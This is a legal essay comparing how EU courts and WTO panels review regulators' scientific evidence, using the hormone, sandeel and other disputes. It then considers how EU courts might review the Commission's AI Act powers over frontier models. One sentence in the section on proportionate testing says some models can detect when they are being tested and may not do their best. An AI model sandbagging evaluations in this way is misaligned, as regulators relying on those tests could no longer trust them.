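Vague goals do not help a government whose risk assessment is inadequate. In *Costa Rica–Avocados* (2022), Mexico challenged Costa Rica's restrictions aimed at keeping out avocado sunblotch viroid, which infects and damages avocado trees. The WTO panel ruled that Costa Rica had not based the restrictions on a proper risk assessment.

In December 2024, a panel under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada ruled for the United States in a dispute over Mexico's restrictions on genetically engineered corn. Mexico had banned the corn in tortillas and dough, and had told its agencies to phase it out of other food and animal feed. The panel found that Mexico had not based these measures on a suitable risk assessment or on relevant scientific principles. Mexico could not justify them with minority scientific views without an assessment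 connecting those views to the corn that Mexicans actually eat.

### Sandeels, seabirds and a disputed 58%

Sandeels are small fish that puffins and other seabirds eat. In March 2024 the British and Scottish governments closed the English waters of the North Sea and all Scottish waters to sandeel fishing, to help declining seabird populations. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Sandeels and Sovereignty*, EU boats, mostly Danish, had held almost all of the quota. The EU challenged the closures in the first case to reach a ruling under its post-Brexit Trade and Cooperation Agreement with the UK.

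That agreement requires governments to base fisheries measures on the "best available scientific advice" and arbitrators to make an "objective assessment of the matter", the same words that WTO panels have to apply. In the hormones dispute, the EU had argued that a reasonable scientific basis should be enough. This time it wanted closer scrutiny and asked the tribunal to consider how far the advice supported the ban. The UK answered that the tribunal needed to look at the science only as far as necessary to decide whether the advice was the best available.

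According to the tribunal's ruling, published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, both sides accepted that arbitrators should not review the merits of the underlying science, offer their own scientific judgment or resolve scientific controversies. The tribunal added that it was not permitted "to offer advice of its own" or to speculate about how it would have obtained advice and designed a measure. But it might have to decide whether the advice counted as scientific, and whether there was "a rational or objective relationship" between the advice and the measure. The Appellate Body had used much the same phrase in the apples case.

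To count as scientific, advice had to be objective, transparent, based on evidence and methodologically rigorous. "Available" advice included any that the government could reasonably have obtained at the time, so a regulator could not improve its position by declining to ask for it. The EU could show that the British advice was "irredeemably flawed" without producing better advice or building a rival model of the North Sea, but the faults had to be very clear.

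The EU mainly challenged a computer model of the North Sea ecosystem. Scientists had developed the original over six years and published it in 2007. In 2015 a working group of the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which advises governments on fisheries, accepted an updated version as a standard. British government advisers then added newer data. The tribunal accepted that their version was not the one the working group had approved.

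To simulate the ban, the advisers estimated that an average of 58% of sandeel fishing took place in UK waters from 2003 to 2020. Using that figure, the model predicted 6% to 8% more seabirds by weight. The EU objected that the calculation left out Norwegian catches, which would raise the total and lower the share from UK waters. It put the correct figure at 39% for 2011 to 2020. The UK replied that no public data showed where in the North Sea the Norwegians had caught their fish.

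The alleged error is less serious than it sounds, because the advisers had also reported results for shares from 38% to 73%. Anyone who preferred the EU's figure could see roughly what the model would predict. Publishing a range does not fix a bad model, but it makes it harder for a challenger to argue that one disputed input misled the decision-maker. Both sides accepted that, for the challenge to succeed, the alleged flaws together had to make a material difference to the results.

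The EU also criticised the model for assuming constant fishing pressure until 2100, since fisheries managers reduce fishing when sandeels are scarce. The UK said the assumption was a standard way to compare a future with fishing to one without it, not a prediction of what managers would do. The tribunal found that the EU had not proved that the assumption was empirically unwarranted.

In the UK-Sandeel arbitration, the tribunal unanimously dismissed the claim about scientific advice. It also upheld the Scottish closure and rejected the claim of discrimination, but it found that the English closure breached the agreement because of "a failure to have regard to the principle of applying a proportionate measure" (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Publication of Ruling in Arbitration Concerning UK-Sandeel*, 2025).

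Proportionality required the tribunal to consider more than the benefit to seabirds, because good evidence that a fishing ban will help them does not show that the government has properly weighed the ban's costs to fishermen. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Interim Report* (2025), the tribunal assessed the English and Scottish closures separately, weighing the benefits of each against its costs and considering whether an alternative was available. The UK had also promised EU boats access to its waters until 30 June 2026, and the tribunal held that this promise limited the UK's freedom to adopt conservation measures until then.

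The two sides could still disagree about how much the UK had lost. Wolters Kluwer describes the English ban as disproportionate, which suggests that the UK had to shrink or lift it. The UK Government called the problem a "procedural error" and said it had no legal obligation to reopen English waters. The ruling gives the government some support, because the tribunal criticised the UK for failing to have regard to a principle and did not order it to end the closure. On 25 June 2025, about eight weeks after the ruling, the government announced that it had retaken the decision using updated advice and evidence, and that English waters would stay closed.

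## Do the EU and WTO tests give different answers on the same evidence?

EU and WTO judges reached opposite results on the European ban on growth hormones in cattle. In 1990 the Court of Justice upheld the ban against the charge that it had no scientific basis. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body held that the ban was not based on a risk assessment. Most of the difference came from what the law required the European Community to show, rather than from WTO panels reviewing science more strictly than EU courts, and for some kinds of flaw the EU test is harder to pass.

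### The ban in Luxembourg

In 1981 the Council banned most hormones in livestock farming, but let member states keep allowing five of them for growth promotion until it had studied them further. Three were natural (oestradiol, progesterone and testosterone) and two synthetic (trenbolone and zeranol). The Council later adopted a directive ending that exception, but the court annulled it on 23 February 1988 because the written procedure used to adopt it broke the Council's own rules. On 7 March the Council adopted the same text again as Directive 88/146.

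Fedesa, a European animal health federation, and several drug companies challenged the British regulations that implemented the new directive. The High Court in London asked the European Court of Justice whether the directive was valid. The Court of Justice answered in *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1990), which lawyers usually call *Fedesa*.

The challengers said scientific evidence showed that all five hormones were safe, but the court declined to decide whether this was true. In paragraph 9 it held that national authorities had assessed the hormones differently, and that the Council could respond by banning them, as the European Parliament and several consumer organisations wanted. Traders were not entitled to expect that a ban could be based "on scientific data alone".

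*Opinion of Mr Advocate General Mischo* (1990) describes what the Council had before it. The Commission had first proposed banning only the two synthetic hormones, stating that, on scientific grounds, the three natural ones would not harm consumers if farmers used them under appropriate conditions. The Parliament thought the science was "far from complete" and wanted to ban all five. Consumer groups had called for boycotts, and the Commission said that meat consumption had already fallen twice because of such campaigns.

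Mischo concluded that the Council could ban the hormones "even in the absence of scientific evidence" of harm and could aim to eliminate "purely hypothetical" risks. The court did not repeat those words, but its refusal to examine the science had much the same effect.

The challengers also argued that labels would have been enough. Mischo replied that someone would have to track each animal's meat from the slaughterhouse to products such as sausages, and that shoppers in most member states would refuse the labelled meat. The second point is odd, since labels give shoppers that choice. But the Council also wanted to remove trade barriers between member states with different rules, and the court accepted that labels would not achieve this while protecting health.

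### The ban in Geneva

The WTO Appellate Body's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), or *EC–Hormones*, covered Directive 88/146 as well as the 1981 directive and a second 1988 directive. A new directive had replaced all three in July 1997 and kept the ban. The case also concerned a sixth hormone, melengestrol acetate (MGA), which the 1981 directive had already banned.

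The panel found three violations of the SPS Agreement. The Appellate Body reversed two of them and upheld only the finding that the ban was not based on a risk assessment (European Commission, 2016).

The scientific evidence the EC had submitted included a 1982 report for its own scientific committees, two reports by the joint FAO/WHO committee on food additives, monographs by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, and material from a 1995 conference. But every study that specifically examined the five hormones as growth promoters concluded that they were safe, usually provided farmers followed good practice. The cancer monographs showed a general risk but had not examined residues in meat.

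One of the panel's own experts, Dr Lucier, was more helpful to the EC. He put the risk from the added oestrogens at between zero and one in a million. The Appellate Body accepted that a government may act on a minority view. But Lucier had not studied residues in meat himself, and the Appellate Body held that his single opinion could not outweigh the studies that examined them.

The EC also argued that farmers might misuse the hormones. The Appellate Body agreed that a risk assessment may cover misuse but found that the EC had not assessed it.

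There was almost no evidence on MGA, partly because the United States and Canada refused to submit studies that they called confidential. The EC still lost. That seems harsh given that its opponents held the data, although the EC had told the panel that it was not relying on Article 5.7, the rule on provisional measures.

### Was it the standard of review, the legal duty or the evidence?

One way to find out is to change one of the three at a time and ask whether the result would have changed.

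The evidence differed, since some of the material in the WTO case was newer than the 1988 directive. But the Court of Justice would presumably have upheld the ban even with the whole WTO file, because it had already declined to check a claim that the hormones were safe, and the extra studies mostly supported that claim.

The standard of review explains more of the difference, but not all of it. Even if the Court of Justice had decided every question of fact afresh, it could still have found support for two of the directive's stated aims, ending distortions of trade and meeting consumers' "anxieties and expectations". National rules did differ and consumers were anxious, whatever the toxicology showed. The light review did matter for proportionality, because a stricter court might have struck down the ban as disproportionate, for example by finding that labels would work. At the WTO, the EC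 asked for a more deferential standard but would probably have lost even with one, because a panel can defer only to a risk assessment that exists. The EC had none for MGA and none that supported banning the other five hormones.

The remaining difference is that Article 5.1 of the SPS Agreement required the EC to base its ban on an assessment of the risk to health, whereas the Court of Justice applied no such requirement to the Council in 1990. The SPS Agreement did not take effect until 1995. *Case Study Two*, part of a working paper from the Jean Monnet Center at New York University, attributes the *Fedesa* ruling to the court's "light touch" with farm legislation and the directive's multiple aims. The aims were probably more important, because the court could hardly have treated the safety evidence as irrelevant if protecting health had been the Council's only aim.

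### The two tests side by side

The comparison below assumes that the WTO case concerns a health measure under the SPS Agreement.

| | EU courts | WTO panels |
|---|---|---|
| What the judges review | Whether the institution acted lawfully, including how it assessed the facts that the statute made relevant | Whether the measure is based on a risk assessment and meets the agreement's other conditions |
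| Whose experts they hear | Mostly the regulator's and the parties'; the court can order its own inquiry but declined to in *Fedesa* | The parties' scientists, and experts chosen by the panel, who may not redo the assessment |
| Minority science | The regulator may depart from its own committee's opinion if its reasons are of a comparable scientific level | Acceptable if it is rigorous, comes from a respected and qualified source and addresses the specific risk |
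| Evidence the regulator left out | A ground for annulment if it was relevant and the regulator had it or should have had it | A possible breach of the duty to take available scientific evidence into account |
| Reasons supplied after the decision | Generally too late | The government may rely on an assessment that it did not consider at the time |
| Level of protection | The institutions choose it, but may not insist on zero risk | The government chooses it, but arbitrary differences between comparable risks may not lead to discrimination or disguised protectionism |
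| Less restrictive alternatives | The regulator should choose the least onerous suitable measure, but judges step in only if its choice is manifestly inappropriate | The complainant must show a reasonably available alternative that restricts trade significantly less and gives the same protection |

The EU and WTO tests differ most on reasons supplied after the decision. The original panel, which reported in 1997, required proof that EC institutions had taken the scientific studies into account, either when they adopted the ban or later. It noted that the directives' preambles did not mention the studies. The WTO Appellate Body rejected this requirement. It held that "based on" describes an objective relationship between a measure and a risk assessment, not what officials had in mind. The assessment could come from another government or an international organisation. The Appellate Body worried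 that the panel's rule would exclude good evidence for measures older than the WTO.

EU law, by contrast, has required institutions since *Afton Chemical* to show that they actually exercised their discretion, and under *Alpharma* they cannot defend a decision with evidence that appeared later. The difference makes some sense, because an EU court is deciding whether an institution did its job, while a WTO panel is deciding whether one country may keep a barrier against another's goods. If good science supports the barrier, the exporting country has less reason to care when officials read it.

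The WTO rule also has a disadvantage for governments. Under Article 2.2 of the SPS Agreement, a measure may not be "maintained without sufficient scientific evidence", so new research can undermine a ban that was lawful when the government adopted it. This cannot happen in the EU courts.

Governments probably also face limits on how far they can fix a flawed risk assessment during a WTO dispute. In *Australia–Apples*, the Appellate Body expected the risk assessment itself to explain how the experts had reached their estimates. A government can submit a better assessment to the panel, but its lawyers may not be able to supply explanations missing from the original.

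The 1997 panel thought it arbitrary to set different levels of protection by banning added hormones while allowing unlimited amounts of the same hormones in foods that naturally contain them, such as eggs and broccoli. The Appellate Body disagreed because it saw a "fundamental distinction" between added and naturally occurring hormones. A government therefore has some room to treat risks differently even when the chemistry is similar.

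### An invented sweetener

Suppose a food agency is assessing a sweetener. Study A, small but well run, found kidney damage in mice. Most toxicologists think the damage is peculiar to mice, but Study A describes a plausible way it could happen in people. The agency's opinion relies on Study A and recommends a ban. Study B used more animals, ran for longer and found no damage. The opinion doesn't mention Study B, which came out a year earlier. The regulator then bans the sweetener because of the opinion.

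Neither EU judges nor a WTO panel would reject the ban merely because Study A presents a minority view. Both would ask whether the study's methods were sound and whether it could support a conclusion about people, but they would not decide whether the sweetener damages kidneys.

The missing study is the bigger problem, because an EU court would probably annul the ban over it. Study B was relevant, and the agency should have known about it. This resembles the titanium dioxide case, in which the committee failed to show that it had considered how particles clump. The regulator could not save the ban by telling the court that Study B used an unsuitable breed of mouse, but it could put that explanation in a new opinion and adopt the ban again.

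Before a WTO panel, the exporting government would argue that the agency had ignored available scientific evidence, contrary to Article 5.2. The United States made the same complaint about the EC's later opinions on hormones, but the panel found that the EC had taken the American evidence into account, according to *Continued suspense* (Hoekman and Trachtman, 2010). The agency in the sweetener case did not take the available evidence into account, so the ban could well fail at the WTO too.

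The two tests can give different results if the government finds a better assessment during the dispute. Suppose another country's agency has weighed both studies and concluded that the sweetener might harm people. Under the 1998 ruling, the WTO panel could not disregard that assessment just because the government had not read it before adopting the ban. The ban might therefore survive at the WTO on an argument that the EU courts would consider too late.

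Small changes to the file produce different results:

- If the opinion discusses Study B and gives a sensible reason for preferring Study A, the ban probably survives in both places, even though most toxicologists disagree with it.
- If Study B comes out two years after the ban, it cannot help a challenger in Luxembourg. In Geneva it could, although the government would argue that Study A was still respectable science.
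- If there is no opinion at all, and the EU legislature bans the sweetener because national rules differ and consumers distrust it, *Fedesa* suggests that the ban could survive in Luxembourg. As a health measure under the SPS Agreement, it would fail in Geneva without a risk assessment from somewhere.

The last version is close to what happened with the hormones. It is also where EU law has changed most since 1990, because a legislature that relied on health grounds would now have to meet the requirements set in *Pfizer* and *Afton Chemical*.

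### Is the WTO test stricter?

The hormone rulings are weak evidence that the WTO applies a stricter standard of review, because the EU and WTO legal duties were so different. A better argument is that the WTO duty is harder to avoid. An EU legislature can often decide what grounds justify a restriction, whereas a WTO member cannot exempt itself from Article 5.1. Panels also examine less restrictive alternatives more closely than EU courts do, although *Korea–Radionuclides* shows that the complainant's proposed alternative must still meet the importing country's full safety goal.

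Hoekman and Trachtman think that the WTO's scientific requirements are "in practice rather weak". They read the 2008 ruling as leaving governments great freedom to choose how much protection to provide, as long as the concern has some scientific basis. In their view, the requirement mainly helps reveal whether a government is protecting its consumers or its producers.

This would explain why the WTO demanded science that the Court of Justice did not. The challengers in *Fedesa* claimed that the ban's real purpose was to reduce Europe's beef surplus. The Court accepted that the institutions had considered the surplus, but found no proof that it was the main purpose. Motives are hard to prove, and a WTO panel can avoid having to judge them by asking for a risk assessment instead. The need for such a check is also greater at the WTO, because countries that exported beef to Europe had no vote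 on the directive, while Britain could vote against it in the Council.

Still, *Australia–Apples* came two years after the ruling that Hoekman and Trachtman discuss, and its test is not lenient toward a government with weak reasoning. The better view is that the WTO test is stricter about whether a health measure has a scientific basis at all, and the EU test is stricter about whether the regulator did the work before it decided. A regulator with good science but poor records of its work would therefore do better at the WTO, while a legislature that documented its work carefully but had little science would do better in the EU courts.

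### Have the tests converged since 2008?

The wording of the two tests has become similar. EU judges ask whether the evidence is reliable and "capable of substantiating" the conclusions, while WTO panels ask whether it comes from a respected source and sufficiently supports the conclusions. *Of Apples and Oranges and Hormones in Beef* compares the WTO cases with judicial review in the EU and the United States, and considers how far the 2008 and 2010 WTO rulings allow more deference.

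Regulators gained more protection in WTO review in 2008. The 1997 panel had misquoted Lucier and misrepresented what its experts said about misuse of the hormones. In 1998 the Appellate Body acknowledged both mistakes but let the findings stand because it did not think the mistakes were egregious. In 2008 it reversed a later panel that had surveyed its experts when it should have started with the EC's own assessment. As a result, a panel can no longer reject a regulator's science by counting experts.

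But the EU courts had already moved in the opposite direction. In 1990 Mischo accepted that the Council could ban hormones over "purely hypothetical" risks. In 2002 the judges in *Pfizer* said a regulator may not act on "purely hypothetical" risks, and in 2005 *Tetra Laval* added a detailed list of checks on evidence. If the tests have converged, they did so because the EU test became stricter before 2008 and the WTO test became more deferential in 2008. *Australia–Apples* then made the WTO test more demanding again, at least for a regulator's own estimates.

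The claim that the two tests have converged is strongest for how judges treat a regulator's reasoning. Both EU and WTO judges now leave the scientific answer to the regulator but require it to show how it reached that answer. The claim is much weaker for the other rows of the table, such as later evidence and less restrictive alternatives, where the rules still differ. The decided cases can't settle whether the tests would give different answers on the same evidence, because the WTO cases concerned apples and fish while the EU cases concerned pigments and business jets.

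In the sandeel arbitration, the EU filed both the European Court of Justice's *Fedesa* judgment and the WTO's 2008 hormones report as legal authorities. This is only slight evidence that the EU and WTO tests converge, since lawyers often cite *Fedesa* for its definition of proportionality rather than its approach to science.

The hormone ban suggests a more practical convergence, in the evidence regulators prepare. After losing at the WTO in 1998, the EC kept the ban and commissioned the scientific work that the Court of Justice had never required. When the EC adopted the replacement directive, CORDIS's *EU bans growth promoting hormones* said that the new law followed a scientific risk assessment and complied with the WTO ruling. By then *Pfizer* required a risk assessment under EU law too. An EU regulator that wants to satisfy both tests has to finish the assessment before it acts, because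 an EU court would not accept a late one, even though a WTO panel might.

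## Which decisions about frontier AI could EU courts review, and how closely?

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over AI models that range from asking questions to ordering a recall, and developers could challenge most of the resulting decisions in the General Court. No such challenge was known by early December 2026, so predicting how one would go means applying older case law to a new statute. Judges would probably check the Commission's technical findings only for manifest error. They would interpret the statute for themselves, but could substitute their own judgment for the Commission's only on the size of a fine. The most similar decided cases concern online platforms. In one, from October 2026, the General Court upheld a decision even though corrected figures suggested that the Commission had the facts wrong.

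### Five powers, from an alert to a fine

The Act has rules for all general-purpose models and extra duties for the most capable ones, those with "systemic risk". The Commission alone enforces these rules, through its AI Office, so disputes go to the EU courts in Luxembourg rather than national courts. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Its best-known change delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written during the negotiations, noted that this delay did not directly affect the Commission's powers over model providers.

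The table follows the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The last two columns are based on general EU law because no court has interpreted these articles.

| Power | Legal trigger | Could the provider sue? | What judges would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert by the scientific panel (Article 90) | The panel has reason to suspect a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk | Almost certainly not, because an alert binds nobody | Nothing yet, though a bad alert could undermine a later decision |
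| Information request (Article 91) | The Commission needs the information to assess compliance, or the panel needs it for its work | Unclear | Whether the request states its legal basis and purpose, and whether the information is necessary |
| Evaluation of a model (Article 92) | The information supplied is insufficient, or the AI Office wants to investigate systemic risks | Probably, once the Commission demands access | The reasons, manifest error and proportionality |
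| Request to comply, mitigate, restrict, withdraw or recall (Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate"; mitigation also requires serious concern after an evaluation | Very probably | The meaning of the trigger afresh, the evidence of risk for manifest error, and proportionality |
| Fine (Article 101) | The provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules, or failed to comply with one of the requests above | Yes | The infringement under the ordinary test, the amount afresh |

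The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, and a provider could challenge that decision much as platforms have challenged their designations under the Digital Services Act.

Member states could sue over any binding decision in the table, as Austria did over nuclear power. Other businesses would find it much harder to sue. A company that built its product on a recalled model would be directly affected, but it would also have to show individual concern, which is difficult because every other customer of the model would be in the same position. Campaigners who want the Commission to do more would find it even harder, because most of these articles say that the Commission "may" act. Most cases would therefore come from developers who think the Commission has gone too far.

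### Alerts and the first information requests

The scientific panel has 60 independent experts and had held its first meeting by 2 August 2026, when enforcement began, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. An alert from the panel lets the Commission use its other powers but doesn't oblige it to. But if the Commission later restricts a model and simply adopts the panel's reasoning, a provider could challenge that reasoning as the Commission's own. The classification of titanium dioxide was annulled on this basis, because the Commission had relied on an expert committee's opinion that contained an error.

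Information requests are the only power in the table that the Commission is known to have used. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, so the date of 29 August given in a Mondaq commentary must be too late.

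According to the commentary on Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission has not named the recipients. In October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about safety and security, and that the requests did not in themselves mean anyone had broken the law. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the first infringement cases will probably concern newer models.

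It is unclear whether a company could have challenged these letters in court. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". When the AI Office supervises a finished AI system, rather than the model inside it, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it replies with incorrect or misleading information. For models, Article 91 does not distinguish simple requests from other requests. It requires the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so.

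EU courts look at an act's legal effects rather than its title, so a provider could argue that the letter binds it and can therefore be challenged. The Commission could answer that the letter is only a preparatory step, and that a provider that refuses to answer can contest the fine. The provider's argument seems stronger, because a company should not have to risk 3% of its turnover to find out whether a question was lawful. This probably no longer matters for the August letters, because the two-month deadline for suing has passed.

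### Testing a model and taking it off the market

Article 92 lets the Commission demand access to a model it is evaluating, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. An implementing regulation, published on EUR-Lex, sets out the detailed rules. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS wrote that the draft also allowed the Commission to ask for a model's hosting infrastructure and its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. A provider would have good reason to sue before handing over its weights, because winning later could not undo the disclosure.

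Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" measures. Judges would very probably treat such a request as a binding decision, because the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

A bigger problem with Article 93 is that, read literally, it lets the Commission take a model off the market on less evidence than it would need to require an extra safeguard. The Commission may require mitigation measures only if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The only condition the article lists for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model is that the measure be necessary and appropriate.

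A court would decide for itself what the article means, and it might well reject this reading. Because a recall is much harsher than a mitigation measure, the court could hold that it requires at least as much concern, or reach a similar result through proportionality. The Commission could reply that the legislature set this condition for mitigation measures but not for recalls, perhaps so that officials could act in an emergency without waiting for an evaluation. A cautious Commission would still do the evaluation before seeking a recall.

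"Serious and substantiated concern" resembles the standard in *Pfizer*, which requires more than conjecture but less than proof. After deciding what the phrase meant, the judges would review the evidence in the usual way.

The provider would also have procedural rights under Article 94, which takes them from the EU's market surveillance rules. Those rules normally give a company at least 10 working days to respond before an authority acts. The General Court recently accepted 10 working days for a platform, reasoning that the platform should already have had its own user figures. An AI developer might have a stronger case that this is too short if it had to run new experiments to answer the Commission's findings.

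Under the amendments, the Commission also directly supervises AI systems, such as chatbots, when the same company makes both the system and the model it is built on. It can inspect premises, accept binding commitments and impose fines. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules from 12 October 2026 that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Investigative steps could restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Companies would see the Commission's file only through outside advisers. This protects business secrets, but it may keep the evidence from the company's own engineers, who are most likely to spot a mistake in a test.

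### How much testing is proportionate?

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them for dangers, but doesn't say how much testing is enough. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) try to answer that question using the three parts of the EU's proportionality test. Mougan and Morlock work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

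On their account, an evaluation is suitable if it gives the regulator enough information about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive to changes in what the model can do, specific to that risk, and scientifically rigorous. It is necessary if no other evaluation gives at least as much information with less burden. The burden must also not clearly outweigh the information gained.

They illustrate this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and points the model to the code that contains planted flaws. BountyBench is closer to how security professionals work but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym has a larger and more varied set of flaws and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could start with the cheap test and move to the more demanding ones if the model passes it or shows other signs of danger.

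Each of the three can give information that the other two can't provide with less burden, so each can count as "necessary" for the amount of information it gives. The necessity test therefore rules out wasteful evaluations but doesn't determine how much a regulator needs to know. That question belongs to the balancing step, which Mougan and colleagues describe as a normative judgment with a scientific basis.

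In court, a provider would presumably argue that a lighter test would have been just as informative. It would struggle to prove this, because researchers have no agreed method for judging whether two evaluations are equally effective. EU judges overturn a choice made under broad discretion only if it is manifestly inappropriate, so the lack of an agreed method would disadvantage the provider more than the Commission.

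The provider would do better to attack the Commission's reasons. If officials demanded a model's weights without explaining why access through an ordinary interface would not be enough, they would struggle to show they had considered the less intrusive option. But they would not always have to start with the least intrusive test. A model's failure on an easy test is reassuring only if the model was doing its best, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

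### What does unlimited jurisdiction add?

The maximum fine for a model provider is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101(5) gives the Court of Justice of the European Union, which includes the General Court, "unlimited jurisdiction" to review decisions fixing a fine. Judges may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Despite its name, this jurisdiction is much narrower than de novo review of the whole case, including the science.

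A decision to fine a company determines whether the company broke the law and how much it should pay. The Commission's fines for cartels are subject to the same kind of jurisdiction, and in *Galp Energía* (2016) the Court of Justice held that this jurisdiction covers only the amount of the fine. EU courts apply ordinary review to the finding that the company broke the law.

Suppose the Commission fines a developer €200 million for failing to reduce the risk that its model would help hackers. The court could lower the fine to €100 million because the breach lasted only a few weeks, or raise it because the company had ignored warnings. It could not use its power to change the fine to order its own tests and declare the model harmless. If the Commission's evidence could not support the finding of a breach, the court would annul the decision, including the fine, under the ordinary standard of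 review.

The amount of a fine depends partly on the gravity of the infringement, and failing to control a dangerous model is graver than failing to control a fairly safe one. A judge who resets the fine may therefore have to form a view of how dangerous the model was. But that view would affect only what the company pays, and the court would decide separately whether any order to restrict the model was lawful.

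A pending case may show how judges use this power against a technology company. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act over its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data. X is challenging the fine, and the Act has an equivalent clause on unlimited jurisdiction. The court should review the Commission's finding that the checkmarks deceived users in the ordinary way, because it concerns the infringement, but the judges can decide for themselves whether the fine is too high.

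### Stripchat's missing users

The Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In February 2023 Technius, the owner of the adult video site Stripchat, reported 31.8 million. It took the analytics firm Similarweb's figure of about 62 million unique visitors and subtracted 49% to exclude "bounces", people who leave after viewing one page.

The Commission objected that Similarweb's count of unique visitors already left out many bounces, so Technius was in effect subtracting them twice. The Commission used the figure of 62 million and designated Stripchat a "very large online platform" in December 2023.

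Similarweb later revised its method and put the figure for the same period at 37.3 million, according to ABC Color's *Justicia UE avala que Bruselas designara a Stripchat como plataforma* (2026). By that figure, Stripchat had never been large enough to be designated. The Commission revoked the designation in 2025, but Technius still wanted the court to annul the original decision, according to Brandstätter's report from the hearing, *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation* (2025).

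The General Court dismissed the case on 14 October 2026. It held that a decision's legality depends on the facts on the date it was made, and that later corrections have no retroactive effect (Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026)). Adnkronos' *Stripchat è piattaforma molto grande* reports that the judges also examined how the Commission had reached its number, and found its method transparent and its criticism of Technius's method adequately explained. The Commission had also used the same Similarweb data that Technius considered reliable.

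Technius argued that Google Trends figures would have exposed the mistake. The court replied that the company had not relied on those figures before the designation, so the Commission did not have to consult them. This puts pressure on companies to submit their evidence early. The Commission should still have to look for obvious evidence itself, because the duty of care continues to apply.

The Commission had never prescribed a method for counting users, but that did not help Technius either. Similarly, the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but the Commission has presented no specific method for calculating it (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026, *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*). After Stripchat, a provider would probably fail if it argued that nobody can comply with a standard that nobody can measure, provided the Commission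 explained the method it had used in the provider's case. The comparison is limited, though, because user numbers have a fixed threshold of 45 million and there is no comparable number for an unacceptable AI risk.

Four months before the Stripchat ruling, Meta won part of a similar case under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates large "gatekeeper" services. In *Meta Platforms Inc v European Commission* (2026), the General Court annulled the designation of Facebook Marketplace. The Commission had already withdrawn that designation in 2025, and the court called the Commission's reasoning "hypothetical and incomplete", according to *Съдът на ЕС*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *General Court partially annuls Meta’s designation as a gatekeeper under the DMA* explains that the Commission's method for identifying business users had become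 inadequate after Meta changed the service in 2023.

Meta, which won, challenged the Commission's reasoning at the time of the decision, whereas Technius, which lost, relied mainly on a correction that came afterwards. Withdrawal does not explain the different outcomes, because both designations had been withdrawn by the time the court ruled.

### When the evidence is older than the model

The decision-date rule will matter more for AI models, which change within months. Suppose the Commission restricts a model in March because tests show that it can help people break into computer networks. In June the developer adds a filter that blocks most such requests, and in September outside researchers find that the March tests exaggerated the model's abilities. A court ruling two years later would ask whether the evidence available in March could support the restriction. The filter and the new research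 would be irrelevant, unless the Commission should have known in March that the tests were flawed.

The rule also stops the Commission from using a serious attack in July to defend a poorly supported decision from March. To rely on the attack, it would have to adopt a new decision.

This rule is fair to regulators, who can't be expected to use data that does not exist yet. Without it, companies would also have a reason to keep suing until the data favoured them. But a restriction stays in force while the evidence for it goes out of date. Article 93 sets no date for reviewing a measure, whereas the ban in *Pfizer* had a deadline for re-examination.

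A developer with new evidence should therefore ask the Commission to lift the restriction. If the Commission refused, the developer could probably challenge the refusal as a separate decision, and the court would then judge the evidence as it stood when the Commission refused. The Commission could make this easier by putting an expiry or review date in the original decision, which would also help it defend the measure as proportionate.

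### Can a court act before the model is obsolete?

Suing does not suspend the Commission's decision. A provider that wants to keep selling its model in the meantime must apply for interim relief. It has to show that it has an arguable case and that it risks serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. The court then weighs the provider's interests against the public's. Pfizer's application failed at this last step because the court's president put public health first.

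Amazon at first won a suspension in September 2023, when the General Court's president paused its duty under the Digital Services Act to publish an archive of the adverts on its store. In March 2024 the vice-president of the Court of Justice accepted that publication could cause Amazon serious and irreparable harm, but he reversed the suspension because it might delay the law's objectives for years. Amazon then lost the main case in November 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *DSA* (2025).

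An AI developer could argue that its harm is irreparable because a model's commercial life is so short that its customers would have moved to a competitor by the time it won the case. Courts usually treat lost sales as harm that money can repair, though a developer might persuade them that losing its position in a fast-moving market is different. It would have a stronger claim if the Commission had demanded the model's weights, because money cannot restore their secrecy. In either case, the judge would have to weigh the company's loss against a possibly very serious danger, and *Pfizer* and *Amazon* suggest that the company would usually lose.

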